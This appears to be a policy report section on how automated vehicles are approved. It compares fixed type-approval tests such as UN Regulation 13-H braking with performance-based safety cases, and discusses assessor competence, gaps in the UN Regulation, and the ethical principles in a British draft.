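Monitoring can also look for warning signs before anybody is hurt. The Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American database. The best measure was the distance to the vehicle ahead. It scored 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This is promising, but the drivers were human, and the measure may work less well for a machine that keeps a perfect distance and fails in some other way.

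### Approval by fixed tests

Conventional type approval works very differently. Under UN Regulation No. 13-H, which covers the brakes of passenger cars, the basic test starts at v = 100 km/h with the engine disconnected from the wheels. The car must stop within a distance, in metres, of

0.1v + 0.006v² = 10 + 60 = 70

The regulation also limits how hard the driver may press the pedal. Two competent laboratories should reach the same verdict on the same car, and a manufacturer knows in advance what it must achieve. The test provides good evidence about ordinary stops on a dry road.

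Fixed tests work less well for encounters with other road users. If a regulator listed a thousand such encounters, a developer could train the system on them, and the list would still omit cases like the pedestrian whom another car threw under a Cruise taxi. A principle such as "respond to hazards" applies to that case even though nobody foresaw it. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft Global Technical Regulation does not prescribe a single performance measure. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, supported performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. Performance-based rules can also still apply when the technology changes, since they do not assume a particular sensor or type of software.

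The drawback is uncertainty about what is good enough. A revised explanation of "competent and careful", which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the concept. They could choose among different approaches, and assessors should not presume that any one is better. One manufacturer could use the driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and another the driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds. Each could argue its case well, and two authorities might reasonably disagree about which to accept.

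Uneven judgement is more serious under mutual recognition, because if one country's authority approves a vehicle too easily, the other countries applying the Regulation accept it too. The draft sets requirements for the competence of approval authorities. Switzerland asked whether these applied to authorities that receive an approval, and a British delegate answered that they applied only to those that grant one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). That spares small countries from hiring experts to repeat the same work, but an importing authority may be unable to recognise a poor assessment.

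Assessors also depend on evidence that the manufacturer selected. Confirmatory tests help, but an assessor can run only a few. Finding the weak point in a safety case of several thousand pages requires an engineer who understands simulation, statistics and machine learning, and a company developing these vehicles may pay that engineer far more than a regulator can.

The Regulation also has simpler faults. In a paper of 30 September, Britain pointed out that some requirements have no specific assessment provisions and some assessments correspond to no requirement. An authority could therefore complete every assessment step and still leave a requirement unchecked. Officials plan to adopt a guidance document in March 2027, but it can only explain the rules, not add obligations. A new working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments. The international motoring federation's *First UN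 Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation of this technology".

Regulators can use fixed tests alongside safety cases, and known dangers are a good first subject for those tests. For example, a regulator could require every robotaxi to pass a demanding school-bus test, and rely on the safety case for situations the tests do not cover. Failing the test would be a clear reason to refuse approval, however persuasive the safety case, though passing would not prove the car safe.

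### The ethical questions in the rules

The British draft addresses ethics by calling for particular care around children, disabled people and others at greater risk, and by covering how risk falls on different groups. Its principle on the distribution of risk is weaker than the department's explanation of it. The explanation says that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group of road users, but the principle rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk. If deaths among drivers fell sharply and deaths among cyclists rose slightly, the rise would count against the vehicles under the explanation's wording, but under the principle the minister would decide whether it was proportionate.

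The principles are also not ranked. A car might have to cross a solid white line to avoid a child, in which case the first principle would conflict with the third. Most people would want it to cross if the other lane was empty. The unmanned aircraft's ranking settled such conflicts in advance, whereas the British draft leaves them to the manufacturer's design and the minister's judgement. The sixth principle is that the vehicle should seek to minimise harm, but it includes no method for comparing a small risk to several passengers with a larger one to a single pedestrian.

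UN experts have also discussed a proposal, made by the organisation Sentient Futures in May 2026, to add animals to the definition of "other road users". The draft already listed animal behaviour that a driving system should deal with, in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting. The definition could matter if a car has to decide how much risk to accept for a dog in the road, because treating the dog only as an obstacle gives no weight to its safety.

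Much of what a PRAISE case would examine lies outside both sets of rules. The ten British principles do not cover whether a wheelchair user can board, what happens to taxi drivers' jobs, or what an operator may do with footage of passers-by. Other laws can deal with some of these matters, and the Act's provisions on permits for automated passenger services address older and disabled passengers. A safety regulator may be right to leave employment policy to others. But an authorisation under these rules would then be evidence that a vehicle can drive safely and legally, with little bearing on whether a city should want the service.
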